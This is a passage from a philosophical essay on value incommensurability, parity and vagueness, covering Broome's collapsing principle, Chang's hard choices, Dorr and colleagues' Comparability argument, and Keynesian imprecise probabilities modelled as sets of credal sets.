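But the second and third populations are the same size, and everyone in the second is better off than anyone in the third. Denying that the second is better therefore violates a weak form of the Pareto principle, on which it is better if everyone is better off. It also invites the levelling-down objection that equality alone cannot justify making everyone worse off. The second population could still be almost better than the third, but that does little to answer these objections when everyone in the second has at least two more units of welfare.

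Rejecting Dominance Addition may not even secure the conclusion Hájek and Rabinowicz want, that a population of drab lives is worse than A. Suppose that we raise the welfare of the people in A far above 100 and add a huge number of people with lives barely worth living, and that the resulting population is almost better than A. By repeatedly applying Inequality Aversion, we can then reach a population of drab lives that is better still. Every ranking that places the intermediate population above A also places the drab one above A, so the drab population is almost better than A too.

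### Which replies are available

Arrhenius and Stefánsson impose a Non-Redundancy constraint, under which a reply must not be enough to block the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion without incommensurability. This rules out several ways of escaping the Pareto problem. For example, someone who gives priority to the worst off could rank A higher than Raised A Plus, whose worst-off people are at 95, but still rank the table's second population higher than the other two. Arrhenius and Stefánsson object that anyone who gives the worst off that much weight would already reject Quantity.

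They dismiss critical-level utilitarianism for the same reason. On this view, an added life makes things better only if its welfare is above a positive critical level. With a critical level of 15, each person counts for their welfare minus 15, so the three populations in the table score −5 million, +4 million and −6 million. The third is then worse than the first, so step 2 fails, and the second is the best of the three, as the Pareto principle requires. But Parfit objects that, on this view, enough people with nearly good lives would be worse than a smaller number of people whose lives were full of suffering.

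If applied strictly, the constraint would also rule out Hájek and Rabinowicz's original answer, because any one of their threshold rankings is enough to block the sequence argument. A fairer test is whether incommensurability makes the reply more plausible. It does when several thresholds are reasonable and none is uniquely correct. A range of permissible critical levels would also pass this test, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson acknowledge in a note that Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal may support such a view.

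Another reply is that populations of different sizes are always incommensurable, so the third population need not be at least as good as the first. Parfit suggested in a lecture that populations of different sizes are only imprecisely comparable in a range of important cases, and Arrhenius (2016) examined this proposal in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. The general rule is hard to believe because it implies that a small population living mostly miserable lives in Stone Age conditions would be no worse than a huge population living in luxury. Parfit abandoned the view.

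Arrhenius and Stefánsson take more seriously the suggestion that one may prefer A to Raised A Plus because A is the only one of the two in which everyone has a fantastic life. Nobody in the table's first population has a fantastic life, so this preference doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle. They find it odd to permit this reason while forbidding a preference for A based on equality, a much more widely recognised value. But the reply has to forbid only a concern for equality strong enough to outweigh a gain for everyone.

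Parfit's own answer avoids the Pareto problem by rejecting the equalising step. He accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A, but holds that B and Raised A Plus are imprecisely equally good, because the best lives in B are slightly worse. The threshold model can give a similar result. Hájek and Rabinowicz apply it only to populations in which everyone is equally well off, but we can extend it by ranking populations by how many people are above a line, with ties broken by total welfare. Suppose there are 99 permissible rankings, with lines at 99.5, 98.5 and so on down to 1.5. All of them respect the Pareto principle and place Raised A Plus above A. But the ranking with its line at 99.5 places Raised A Plus above B, since nobody in B is above the line, so B is only almost better than Raised A Plus. A large population at welfare level 1 is worse than A in all 99 rankings.

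Arrhenius and Stefánsson anticipate this kind of move and object that it violates a more compelling principle, Non-Elitism. Roughly, this principle says that a slight loss to one of the best-off people can always be outweighed if enough of the worst-off people gain at least as much. Suppose that one person falls from 100 to 99 while a billion people rise from 10 to 11. In the ranking with its line at 99.5, this change is for the worse, however many people gain. So the change is only almost an improvement, which Arrhenius and Stefánsson find too implausible to accept. This is a better objection to the threshold model than the Pareto problem, which arises only for those who try to keep Inequality Aversion. Parfit admits that his own claim about B and Raised A Plus is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

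## Vague comparisons and degrees of determinacy: Broome's alternative

Hájek and Rabinowicz's reply to the sequence argument needs several rankings that order the populations differently. These rankings need not be permissible preferences and could instead be different ways of making the word "better" precise. On this rival reading, which Broome defends, one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) always holds between two trips, but it can be indeterminate which.

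The usual model of such indeterminacy is supervaluation. "Tall" is vague, but we could make it precise by choosing any of several acceptable cut-offs. Each choice is a sharpening. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. If a man's height lies between the lowest and highest acceptable cut-offs, "he is tall" is neither true nor false. But "he is either tall or not tall" is true, because it is true on every sharpening.

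In the trips example, each admissible weight on wildlife, from 0.3 to 0.7, becomes a sharpening of "better". Australia is better at 0.7, South America is better at 0.3, and the trips are equally good at 0.5. It is therefore true that one of the three relations holds, but not true of any particular one that it does. The small-improvement argument fails at its first step, because "The Australian trip is neither better nor worse" is true only on the sharpening at 0.5. We can say only that the trip is neither determinately better nor determinately worse.

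Hájek and Rabinowicz define a statement's degree of determinacy as the share of sharpenings on which it holds, or the measure of that set if there are infinitely many sharpenings. With $590 off, "the Australian trip is better" is determinate to degree 0.99, so the trip is almost determinately better. We can reread their three-ranking example, with its series of holidays from the grand hotel to the tent, the same way.

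| Comparison | Share of rankings | If the rankings are permissible preferences | If the rankings are sharpenings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good hotel over grand hotel | 2/3 | Almost better | Almost determinately better |
| Guesthouse over good hotel | 2/3 | Almost better | Almost determinately better |
| Tent over guesthouse | 2/3 | Almost better | Almost determinately better |
| Grand hotel over tent | 1 | Better | Determinately better |

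The numbers are the same on both readings, so we cannot tell from the formal structure which is right. A supervaluationist can also give some sharpenings more weight than others, and can choose the weights to fit our judgements, as Hájek and Rabinowicz do.

The readings still describe the series differently. On each of the three rankings, exactly one step down in comfort is a change for the worse. If the rankings are sharpenings, it is true that one of the steps makes the holiday worse, but it is indeterminate which. If they are permissible preferences, none of the steps makes the holiday worse, because each pair of neighbouring holidays is on a par.

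### The collapsing argument

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) argues that vagueness leaves no room for the kind of incommensurability that Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz believe in. He calls indeterminacy hard if it is false that either item is better and false that they are equally good. He calls it soft if it is neither true nor false that either is better. We can see which kind we are dealing with by keeping the South American trip fixed and varying the price of the Australian one. A big enough discount makes the Australian trip better, and a big enough surcharge makes it worse. Suppose a zone of hard indeterminacy lies in between.

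1. At every price in the zone, it is false that Australia is better and false that South America is better.
2. The zone has no exact edge. At some prices near its edge, perhaps with about $600 off, it is neither true nor false that Australia is better.
3. At those prices it is false that South America is better, since Australia is either better or still in the zone.
4. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Broome calls this the collapsing principle, and he intends it to cover all comparatives.
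5. So Australia is better at those prices, which contradicts step 2.

A zone of hard indeterminacy must therefore have sharp edges. Broome cannot believe that there is an exact but undetectable point at which one colour stops being redder than another, and he thinks the same about goodness, so he concludes that the indeterminacy is soft throughout.

The argument depends on step 4. Broome supports it with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the two candidates are Exe and Wye, and that "Wye is greater" is false while "Exe is greater" is not. The suburb should plainly go to Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be plain unless Exe were greater. But it can also be explained without assuming that Exe is greater. Exe is the safe choice because giving Exe the suburb cannot wrong a greater candidate, while giving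 it to Wye might.

Broome admits that the principle also has a drawback. Even soft indeterminacy has a sharp boundary between prices at which "Australia is better" is true and prices at which it is not true. He finds this hard to believe too, but calls soft indeterminacy "the lesser of two evils" because the change is less abrupt than one from true to false.

Under a more general version of the principle, x is better than y if "x is better than y" is more true than "y is better than x". With $100 off, Australia is better on about 58% of the sharpenings and South America on about 42%. If these percentages measure how true the two statements are, Australia is simply better, and the comparison could be vague only if the percentages were equal. Broome avoids this result by denying that degrees of truth can always be compared. On his view, as the discount grows, "Australia is better" becomes more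 true and "South America is better" less true, but neither is more true than the other until the zone ends. He concedes that this conflicts with the intuition that "Australia is better" is nearly true near the top of the zone. So anyone who says that a trip is almost determinately better must either reject the general principle or deny that degrees of determinacy are degrees of truth.

### Counterexamples to the principle

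Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious. One of his counterexamples, restated in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, concerns two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal except that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill. Beth is clearly not the better philosopher. But if it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher, it is also indeterminate whether Alf is better. Broome replied that the example assumes a kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept the principle.

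Elson offers a case that does not depend on whether a feature is relevant. He prefers to holiday in large countries, but size otherwise makes no difference to him, so Russia is no better than the United States for being larger. Suppose that Ireland is not large, China is large and France is a borderline case, and that the three are equally good in all other respects. It is false that Ireland is better than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is better, and given Elson's preferences, this requires France to be large. By the same reasoning, China is better than France, which requires France not to be large, so the principle produces a contradiction from an ordinary borderline case.

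Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, replies that France might be better than Ireland just by being borderline large, which would remove the contradiction. He still finds the collapsing principle implausible. In his example, baldness makes someone a worse cavalier, and two prospective cavaliers are alike except that one is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. The borderline bald one is surely not better, but it should be indeterminate whether the other is better.

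Broome has since sided with Elson. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he points out that France and Ireland are equally good on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France. The principle requires France to be better on every sharpening, so it is not true in general.

A discount of exactly $600 on the Australian trip gives the same result. Australia is better at every admissible weight except 0.3, where the trips tie. The principle would make Australia better despite the tie. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version to avoid such counterexamples. It implies only that x is better than y or equally good, which is true of Australia at this price. The weaker principle would still rule out hard indeterminacy with vague edges, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

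He does point out that Elson's case contains no hard indeterminacy. Any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely equally good. He also thinks that the original principle may hold in common cases. But then the collapsing argument works for the trips only if they are one of those cases, which a defender of incommensurability will deny. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the principle against most objections but concludes that, without a better argument for it, the debate seems to reach a stalemate.

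### Broome's case without the principle

Broome's 2022 chapter relies more on the idea that incommensurability is graded. Each further discount brings the Australian trip closer to being better. Vagueness explains this because Australia is better with $200 off on every sharpening where it is better with $100 off, and on some others too. In a zone of hard indeterminacy, by contrast, it is equally false at every price that Australia is better.

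Broome allows that a defender of hard indeterminacy could add a gradation by other means, and Hájek and Rabinowicz have done so. Every permissible ranking that puts Australia first with $100 off also puts it first with $200 off, and some other permissible rankings put it first only with $200 off. Broome compares sets in the same way, so gradation is not a reason to prefer his account to theirs.

His other argument concerns a series of choices. He illustrates it with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The choice between trips has the same structure if a traveller gives up a discounted trip to Australia for one to South America on Monday, then gives up the South American trip for the Australian one at full price on Tuesday.

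If "better" is vague, we can show that the traveller has made a mistake. On every sharpening, either discounted Australia is better than South America or South America is better than full-price Australia, so at least one of the traveller's two choices is wrong. With an even spread over the weights, Monday's choice is wrong on about 58% of the sharpenings and Tuesday's on 50%. It is therefore determinately true that at least one choice was wrong, but indeterminate which.

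Rabinowicz can reply that no permissible ranking supports both choices. Broome answers that the traveller may have changed preferences overnight, and it is hard to say why this would be impermissible. But Broome doesn't think Monday's choice binds the traveller on Tuesday either. Someone who regrets turning down Australia may reasonably pay to reverse the decision. In practice, then, the accounts give the traveller much the same freedom on Tuesday, but they disagree about whether the two choices together include a mistake.

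### Chang on hard and borderline cases

Chang denies that there is any mistake. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, also in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, she gives the example of someone who chooses interior design over banking and then gives up design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She thinks hard choices are points in life where we may change direction, even if we lose something by it. If one option were always at least as good as the other, reasons would settle everything, including when to toss a coin, and we could never decide for ourselves what to do. Broome and Chang therefore agree that the series of choices would be a mistake if hard cases were vague, but he treats this as support for the vagueness account and she treats it as an objection.

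Chang's other argument is about settling cases by stipulation. If we decide to call a borderline bald man bald, no further question remains about whether he is, but if we decide to call the Australian trip better, the question of how the trips compare is still open. Chang calls this openness resolutional remainder. It is not a feeling of unease, and it does not depend on high stakes. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled how they compare in beauty, even though little depends on the answer.

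One response is that evaluative questions always remain open after a stipulation, even when they are vague. Chang replies that vagueness would then no longer explain what makes these comparisons hard. She accepts that some evaluative words, such as "disgusting", are vague. If we add perfume to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, the point at which we stop calling the smell disgusting is arbitrary. But that case involves drawing a line through a series of similar things, and comparing two very different careers does not.

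The contrast with baldness may show less than Chang thinks. If a prize were reserved for bald men, calling a borderline man bald would not settle whether he deserved it. Perhaps a question remains open whenever its answer affects something other than how we use a word, and this can be true of questions that contain vague words.

Elson later defended the vagueness view without the collapsing principle in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, arguing that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. According to Chang, he argues that uncertainty about how to trade off the components of a value is itself a reason to suspect vagueness. She replies that philosophers who disagree about how to balance the components of justice are having a substantive dispute, rather than merely proposing different sharpenings of the word "just".

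### The argument from language

In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) approach the question through grammar. Their principle of Comparability is that if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The "if" clause excludes things to which the comparison does not apply. They hold that the principle is valid for every English comparative, because it best explains why certain inferences seem so secure. One example is the inference from "Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan" to "Parmesan is better". This would not follow if the ranking were incomplete, since the two cheeses could be incommensurable.

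In their view, people who offer supposed counterexamples often overlook vagueness, saying that one thing is not at least as good as another when they are entitled to say only that it is not definitely at least as good.

From Comparability, with some further premises, Dorr and colleagues derive striking conclusions about people. The first is that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences:

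1. A person prefers x to y if and only if they like x more than y, and is indifferent if and only if they like the two equally.
2. "Likes more" is a comparative, so Comparability applies to it.
3. So anyone who has some preferences about x and some about y either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.

To support the first premise, they note that Finnish and Mandarin speakers would naturally express "I prefer tea to coffee" as "I like tea more than coffee". A traveller who seems to have no preference between Australia and South America therefore either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, but may not know which. The same reasoning implies that even irrational people cannot have intransitive preferences.

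They also conclude that everyone has a real-valued credence in any proposition in which they have some confidence, and that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do, want or believe. If they are right, a person whose committee members disagree about rain still has a precise credence, though it may be vague which one. Dorr and colleagues recognise that some readers will find these conclusions so implausible that they reject Comparability instead.

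Rabinowicz derived the transitivity of preference from the meaning of "more", and Dorr and colleagues derive completeness from the same word. If their logic of "more" is right, no ranking can have gaps, so nothing is incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense. Parity remains possible, because two travellers with complete preferences can rank the trips in opposite ways. The threat to parity comes from applying Comparability to "good" itself.

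Hájek and Rabinowicz have two replies. First, "better" in their model may be a term of art. Logicians call one statement at least as strong as another if it entails the other, which leaves many pairs of statements unranked. Dorr and colleagues accept that such technical terms violate Comparability. Hájek and Rabinowicz claim that their "better" is exact, simple, fruitful and close to the ordinary word, as a technical definition should be. Second, they point to their imagined society in which standing depends on ancestry, where the comparative is incomplete without being vague.

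The first reply is a partial concession, because if "better" is a technical term, Hájek and Rabinowicz's theory no longer contradicts someone who says that, in the ordinary sense, one of the two trips must be at least as good as the other. Gustafsson makes a related complaint about the fitting-attitude analysis, which is that "ought to be preferred" lacks the grammatical comparative form of "better". Hájek and Rabinowicz could answer that what matters is which preferences we ought to have, whatever the resulting relation is called in English.

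### Whether anyone is making a mistake

The two readings differ substantively in how they answer that question about preferences. Suppose that one traveller prefers Australia and another prefers South America, and that we ought to prefer whatever is better and be indifferent between things that are equally good. If "better" is vague, then on every sharpening at least one traveller has the wrong preference. So it is true that someone is making a mistake, although it is indeterminate who. If instead both preferences are permissible, neither traveller is making a mistake.

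The readings also differ over whether the question "which trip is better?" already has an answer. For Hájek and Rabinowicz, it has a complete one: neither trip is better, and they are not equally good. The travellers still have to form a preference, but doing so does not uncover or create a fact about which trip is better. On Broome's account, the question has no determinate answer until we make "better" more precise.

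Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer their reading because they think we may weigh different respects differently, within limits. Broome can describe the same latitude as indeterminacy in how much wildlife matters. Hájek and Rabinowicz admit they cannot conclusively decide between the two accounts. The choice seems to depend on whether we think a traveller with the opposite preference may be entirely right, or only that nothing determines which traveller is wrong.

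### When the permissible rankings are themselves vague

Vagueness and incommensurability can also occur together. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and adds vagueness to his model of value. The class of permissible rankings may have no exact boundary. There are then several ways of making "permissible" precise, and two trips may be on a par under some of them but not others.

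Suppose it is vague whether the lowest admissible weight on wildlife is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, while the highest is always 0.7. The table gives the share of permissible rankings that favour the Australian trip in each case, assuming an even spread over the weights.

| Discount on the Australian trip | Lowest weight 0.25 | Lowest weight 0.30 | Lowest weight 0.35 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
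| $300 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Determinately on a par |
| $500 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1 | Indeterminate whether Australia is better or the trips are on a par |
| $800 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Australia is determinately better |

The example also shows that the two kinds of degree can differ. With $500 off, Australia ranks higher in at least 81% of the permissible rankings wherever we draw the boundary. But Australia is better on only one of the three ways of drawing it, so "Australia is better" has a degree of determinacy of 1/3 if the three count equally.

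The collapsing principle forbids this combination. With $500 off, it is false that South America is better and not false that Australia is, so the principle implies that Australia is better. Defenders of parity who want its boundaries to be vague must therefore reject the principle, at least for "better". Parfit, too, allowed for both phenomena, since he thought that some pairs are determinately imprecisely equal and that for others it is indeterminate whether one is better or they are imprecisely equal.

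## Probabilities that cannot be ranked: from Keynes to sets of credal sets

Rabinowicz's model of value needs only an attitude that can favour one item over another and a standard for which attitudes are permissible. Belief has both, since people are more confident in some propositions than in others, and only some patterns of confidence are reasonable on the evidence. Long before the debate about parity, Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that evidence may leave two propositions unranked. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, examines the book's relevance for decision theory and emphasises its idea that probabilities often have no numerical value.

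### Black clouds and a high barometer

Keynes imagines setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, which suggests fine weather, but the clouds are black. He argues that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. Whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary, and it is rational to decide on a whim. Keynes adds that it is not always rational to balance the two signs, which, as Rabinowicz points out, could mean that we need not or that we should not. Keynes is more definite when he compares three scientific generalisations, one based on the most experiments, another on the most carefully varied experiments, and a third with the widest scope. He thinks there is surely no answer to which is the most probable.

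Keynes argues that we often confuse not knowing a probability with lacking evidence, in reply to the objection that each proposition has a numerical probability that we do not know. When a railway passenger looks up the accident statistics, they gain new evidence, and a fatal accident has a new probability relative to it. They do not discover what the probability was on the earlier evidence.

For Keynes, one probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty. He compares this to similarity. A book bound in blue goatskin and a book bound in red calfskin are both more like a book bound in red goatskin than a book bound in blue calfskin is. But there may be no answer to which of the two is more like the red goatskin book.

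Keynes drew probabilities as points on several paths that run from impossibility to certainty and sometimes cross. Only one path contains the numerical probabilities. We can rank two probabilities if and only if we can get from one to the other by moving steadily towards certainty along the paths. A probability without a number may therefore still be lower than one with a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes that Brian Weatherson interprets Keynes using sets of probability functions. A credal set with two members is enough to reproduce the diagram. The letters below are Keynes's, and the numbers are invented.

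| Proposition | Credence in function 1 | Credence in function 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| U | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| V | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| W | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Only A has a numerical probability, because both functions assign it the same value. V has no numerical probability, but it is lower than A in both functions. X and Y are higher than W in both, but which of the two is higher, and how each compares with A, depends on the function. U is not ranked against any of the others. It is unclear whether Keynes would have approved of this model, since he took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, not the strength of anyone's belief.

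### Probability as the credence we ought to have

Rabinowicz connects probability with belief just as the fitting-attitude analysis connects value with preference. A proposition is probable to degree k if and only if we ought to have credence k in it, given the evidence.

Rabinowicz finds this view in several nineteenth-century writers. In 1847, for example, Augustus De Morgan discussed d'Alembert's belief that the odds of getting a head within two tosses of a coin were two to one. The correct odds are three to one, because three of the four equally likely results include a head. De Morgan said the probability was three to one whatever d'Alembert believed, because this is how confident a person ought to be.

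The analysis allows credence to conflict with judgements of probability. A nervous flyer may be more confident of a crash than he thinks the evidence warrants. This conflict is hard to describe if probabilities are just a person's credences. If probabilities are frequencies or physical tendencies, we need a further argument that beliefs should follow them, whereas Rabinowicz's analysis makes this true by definition. He does not argue directly for the analysis, and his model requires only that each side of the definition holds whenever the other does.

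In the model, a state of belief is a credal set. If the functions in the set do not all rank two propositions in the same way, the person has a credence gap between them. K is now the class of all states of belief that are permissible on the evidence, so it is a set of credal sets. The relations of probability follow the same pattern as those of value:

- A is **more probable** than B if and only if every state in K is more confident in A than in B.
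- A and B are **equally probable** if and only if every state in K is equally confident in both.
- A and B are **on a par** if and only if some state in K is more confident in A and another is more confident in B.
- A and B are **incomparable** if and only if every state in K has a credence gap between them.

With four possible stances towards each pair, there are again fifteen possible relations.

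### One imprecise state or several precise ones

Suppose one probability function, based on the barometer, gives rain a credence of 0.3, and another, based on the clouds, gives it 0.7. The relation between rain and no rain can be quite different depending on whether the two functions belong to the same permissible state or to different ones.

| Permissible states of belief | Permissible attitudes | Relation |
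| --- | --- | --- |
| One state, containing both functions | A gap | Incomparable |
| Two states, each containing one function | More confident in rain, or in no rain | On a par |
| Three states: each function alone, and both together | Either of these, or a gap | On a par |
| One state with one function, but it is indeterminate which | Indeterminate | One is more probable, but it is indeterminate which |

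If the only permissible state contains both functions, anyone who is 0.7 confident of rain is making a mistake. If there are instead exactly two permissible states, each containing one function, two walkers with opposite expectations can both be right, and a walker with no view is making a mistake. Keynes's diagram does not distinguish these cases. One proposition is more probable than another whenever every function in every permissible state assigns the first a higher probability, so the table of seven propositions produces the same order in both cases.

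It seems harsh to forbid a gap when opposite expectations are both permissible. Rabinowicz considers a condition, Probability Mirror, that would allow such gaps. It requires some permissible state in which a person is more confident in one proposition than another exactly when the first is more probable, and equally confident exactly when the two are equally probable. A state that pools the functions from every permissible state would match the probabilities in this way. A cautious person could then remain undecided about every pair that the evidence leaves unranked.

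The boundary of K may itself be vague. Suppose that every precise credence in rain from 0.3 up to some limit is permissible, but the limit's exact location between 0.65 and 0.75 is vague. Rabinowicz describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets and propositions of the form "it won't rain, or one of the first n tickets will win", which become slightly more probable as n increases. For n up to 461, the proposition is determinately on a par with rain. From n = 667, it is determinately more probable, and in between it is indeterminate which relation holds. Rabinowicz concludes that a theory with incommensurable probabilities also needs vagueness, although vagueness does not require incommensurability.

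### Does the evidence permit only one state?

Uniqueness is the claim that a body of evidence permits only one state of belief, and permissivism is its denial. Uniqueness excludes parity but allows propositions to be incomparable, because the one permissible state may contain several probability functions. Rabinowicz suspects that Keynes would have accepted both Uniqueness and incomparability, since Keynes held that the evidence objectively fixes what is probable. Harold Jeffreys went further in 1931, claiming that each proposition has exactly one probability on given data and that anyone who assigns a different one is "simply wrong".

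Rabinowicz sides with the permissivists. He quotes Gideon Rosen, who observes that jurors can disagree about a difficult case, and palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. Rabinowicz infers that if opposite conclusions from the same evidence can both be reasonable, both are permissible.

A defender of Uniqueness can resist this inference by distinguishing a blameless belief from a correct response to the evidence. A juror who gives one witness slightly too much weight may still be reasonable by ordinary standards. Schoenfield drew a similar distinction in the detective case. To establish parity, Rabinowicz needs the stronger claim that the evidence itself permits more than one weighting.

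Konek describes the view that we ought to adopt the least informative state of belief consistent with our evidence. A ranking with gaps is less informative than any ranking that fills them in, so this view often favours a gap over a precise credence. If the barometer and the clouds do not settle how likely rain is, a walker who picks 0.7 claims more than the evidence supports.

The case for parity seems weaker for propositions than for trips. A traveller can explain giving wildlife extra weight by saying she loves animals. A walker who trusts the barometer over the clouds needs a different kind of reason, such as the barometer's record of success. If the walker knows that record, it may settle how much weight the barometer deserves, but otherwise the extra trust looks arbitrary. The palaeontologists are a better case for parity, because there may be no track record from which they could learn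 how to weigh such different kinds of evidence.

### A lottery ticket on each side

Gert's Range Rule has a counterpart for belief, under which one proposition is more probable than another if its lowest permissible credence exceeds the other's highest. Rabinowicz shows that this rule fails just as Gert's did for the four trips.

Suppose there are just two permissible states, with precise credences in rain of 0.3 and 0.7. We can add the unrelated lottery ticket, with its 0.01 chance of winning, to no rain as well as to rain.

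| Proposition | Credence in state 1 | Credence in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Rain, or the ticket wins | 0.307 | 0.703 |
| No rain | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| No rain, or the ticket wins | 0.703 | 0.307 |

Adding the ticket raises the credence in both states. But "rain, or the ticket wins" is not more probable than no rain, because it has far less credence in state 1. Similarly, "no rain, or the ticket wins" is not more probable than rain, because of state 2. The proof used for the discounted trips also shows that the range rule cannot give all of these results.

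Separate ranges would also allow a credence of 0.7 in rain but only 0.307 in "rain, or the ticket wins". This is incoherent, since the second proposition is true whenever it rains.

The case against ranges is therefore stronger for belief than for value. Someone can deny that a discount makes a trip better, but by a theorem of probability, adding the ticket raises any credence in rain that is below 1.

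### Twice as probable, without a number

Rabinowicz's model of value uses rankings that may contain gaps, so he could have represented states of belief as rankings of propositions. He uses sets of numerical functions instead because we also make quantitative claims about probability. One proposition can be twice as probable as another even though neither has a numerical probability. For this to hold in the model, every function in every permissible state need only give the first proposition exactly twice the credence of the second.

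For example, suppose a fair coin toss is independent of the weather, and compare "it will rain" with "it will rain and the coin will land heads". If permissible credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.7, those in the longer proposition run from 0.15 to 0.35. Neither proposition has a single probability, but rain is twice as probable as the longer proposition because it is so on every permissible credence function. Still, the range rule would count the two propositions as on a par, because their ranges overlap between 0.3 and 0.35.

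Differences can also be exact. If every function gives a credence of 0.1 to snow without rain, then "rain or snow" is more probable than rain by exactly 0.1. A list of rankings and exact credences could not record either fact, because rain has no exact credence. This fits Keynes's view that numerical comparison is possible only in special cases.

### Measuring confidence with urns

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's conclusion that everyone has real-valued credences threatens this model, because it leaves no room for gaps. Dorr and colleagues cite Keynes's walker as a denial of Comparability, their principle that comparatives are complete. Their argument uses urns as a measuring device, and we can apply it to the walker:

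1. For any fraction from 0 to 1, someone could have exactly that credence in some proposition. For example, a person who is sure that someone will draw a ball fairly from an urn of 40 red and 60 green balls can have a credence of 0.4 in red.
2. "More confident" is a comparative. By Comparability, the walker is therefore more confident of rain than this person is of red, less confident, or equally confident.
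3. The same is true for every other fraction, so exactly one real number separates the fractions below the walker's confidence from those above it.
4. This number does everything we could ask of a measure of confidence, so it is the walker's credence in rain.

Someone who represents the walker with credences from 0.3 to 0.7 will reject step 2. On this view, the walker is more confident of rain than of drawing red from an urn that is 20% red, and less confident of rain than of drawing red from one that is 80% red. If the urn is 40% red, the walker's confidence in rain and in drawing red cannot be ranked. Dorr and colleagues reply that we mistake not knowing our own credence for not having one. Keynes's answer about the railway statistics does not address this reply, because it concerns how probable a proposition is on the evidence, whereas Dorr and colleagues are describing how confident the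 walker actually is.

If Dorr and colleagues are right, only precise states of belief are possible, so nothing is incomparable. Parity could still exist if several precise states were permissible. But they also argue that we ought to take the best available option, and that two options are very rarely exactly tied for best. If this applies to states of belief, almost always only one is permissible, and parity is ruled out too. Both arguments depend on Comparability, so a defender of incommensurable probabilities must reject it for "more confident" to keep incomparability and for "better" to keep parity.

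### Almost-better steps and the lottery paradox

The analogy between value and belief takes two forms. Rabinowicz's model of probability pairs preference with credence, whereas Hájek and Rabinowicz compare degrees of commensurability with degrees of belief. They observe that traditional epistemology divided attitudes into belief, disbelief and agnosticism, and that degrees of belief replaced this crude scheme. They want degrees of commensurability to refine the catch-all category of incommensurability in the same way.

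Both schemes had puzzles that degrees help to solve. In the lottery paradox, exactly one of 100 tickets will win, so each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. If 0.99 is high enough for belief, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which we know to be false. With degrees, we can say that each ticket is very likely to lose, while the probability that they all lose is 0.

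Hájek and Rabinowicz's misleading series of 101 options has the same structure as a 100-ticket lottery. Each of the 100 rankings fails to support exactly one step, a different one for each ranking, so we can match each ranking with a possible winning ticket and each step with the statement that a particular ticket will lose. No ranking supports all 100 steps, just as no draw makes every ticket lose. The p + q − 1 bound is also the lower bound on the probability of a conjunction whose conjuncts have probabilities p and q.

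For both statements and rankings, how much is lost depends on how the exceptions overlap. In the related preface paradox, an author believes each statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book has 100 statements, each with an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.37. If the statements would all be false in exactly the same circumstances, that probability would be 0.99.

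The parallel is incomplete, however, because the end of a series of options is not simply the conjunction of its steps. The three rankings below illustrate this, with the highest option at the top.

| Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each option is above its predecessor in two of the three rankings, but no ranking places every option above its predecessor. Option 4 is still better than option 1, because it is above option 1 in every ranking. This differs from the lottery, where a conjunction with no probability left is certainly false. The last option in a series can be better than the first even when no permissible ranking includes every step as an improvement. The arithmetic allows a series of near-improvements to end in a worsening but does not guarantee it.

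The paradoxes also raise problems for different concepts. "Better" requires complete agreement, but ordinary belief does not seem to require certainty. If belief requires only high probability, then we can believe each of several statements without being entitled to believe them all together.

### Weights that are not credences

The formula for degrees of commensurability carries over easily to Rabinowicz's model of probability. Suppose every precise credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, and we spread the weight evenly over these states. We can then calculate the share of states that assign a higher probability to "rain, or the ticket wins" than to no rain.

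| Ticket's chance of winning | Share of permissible states |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Above about 0.57 | 1 |

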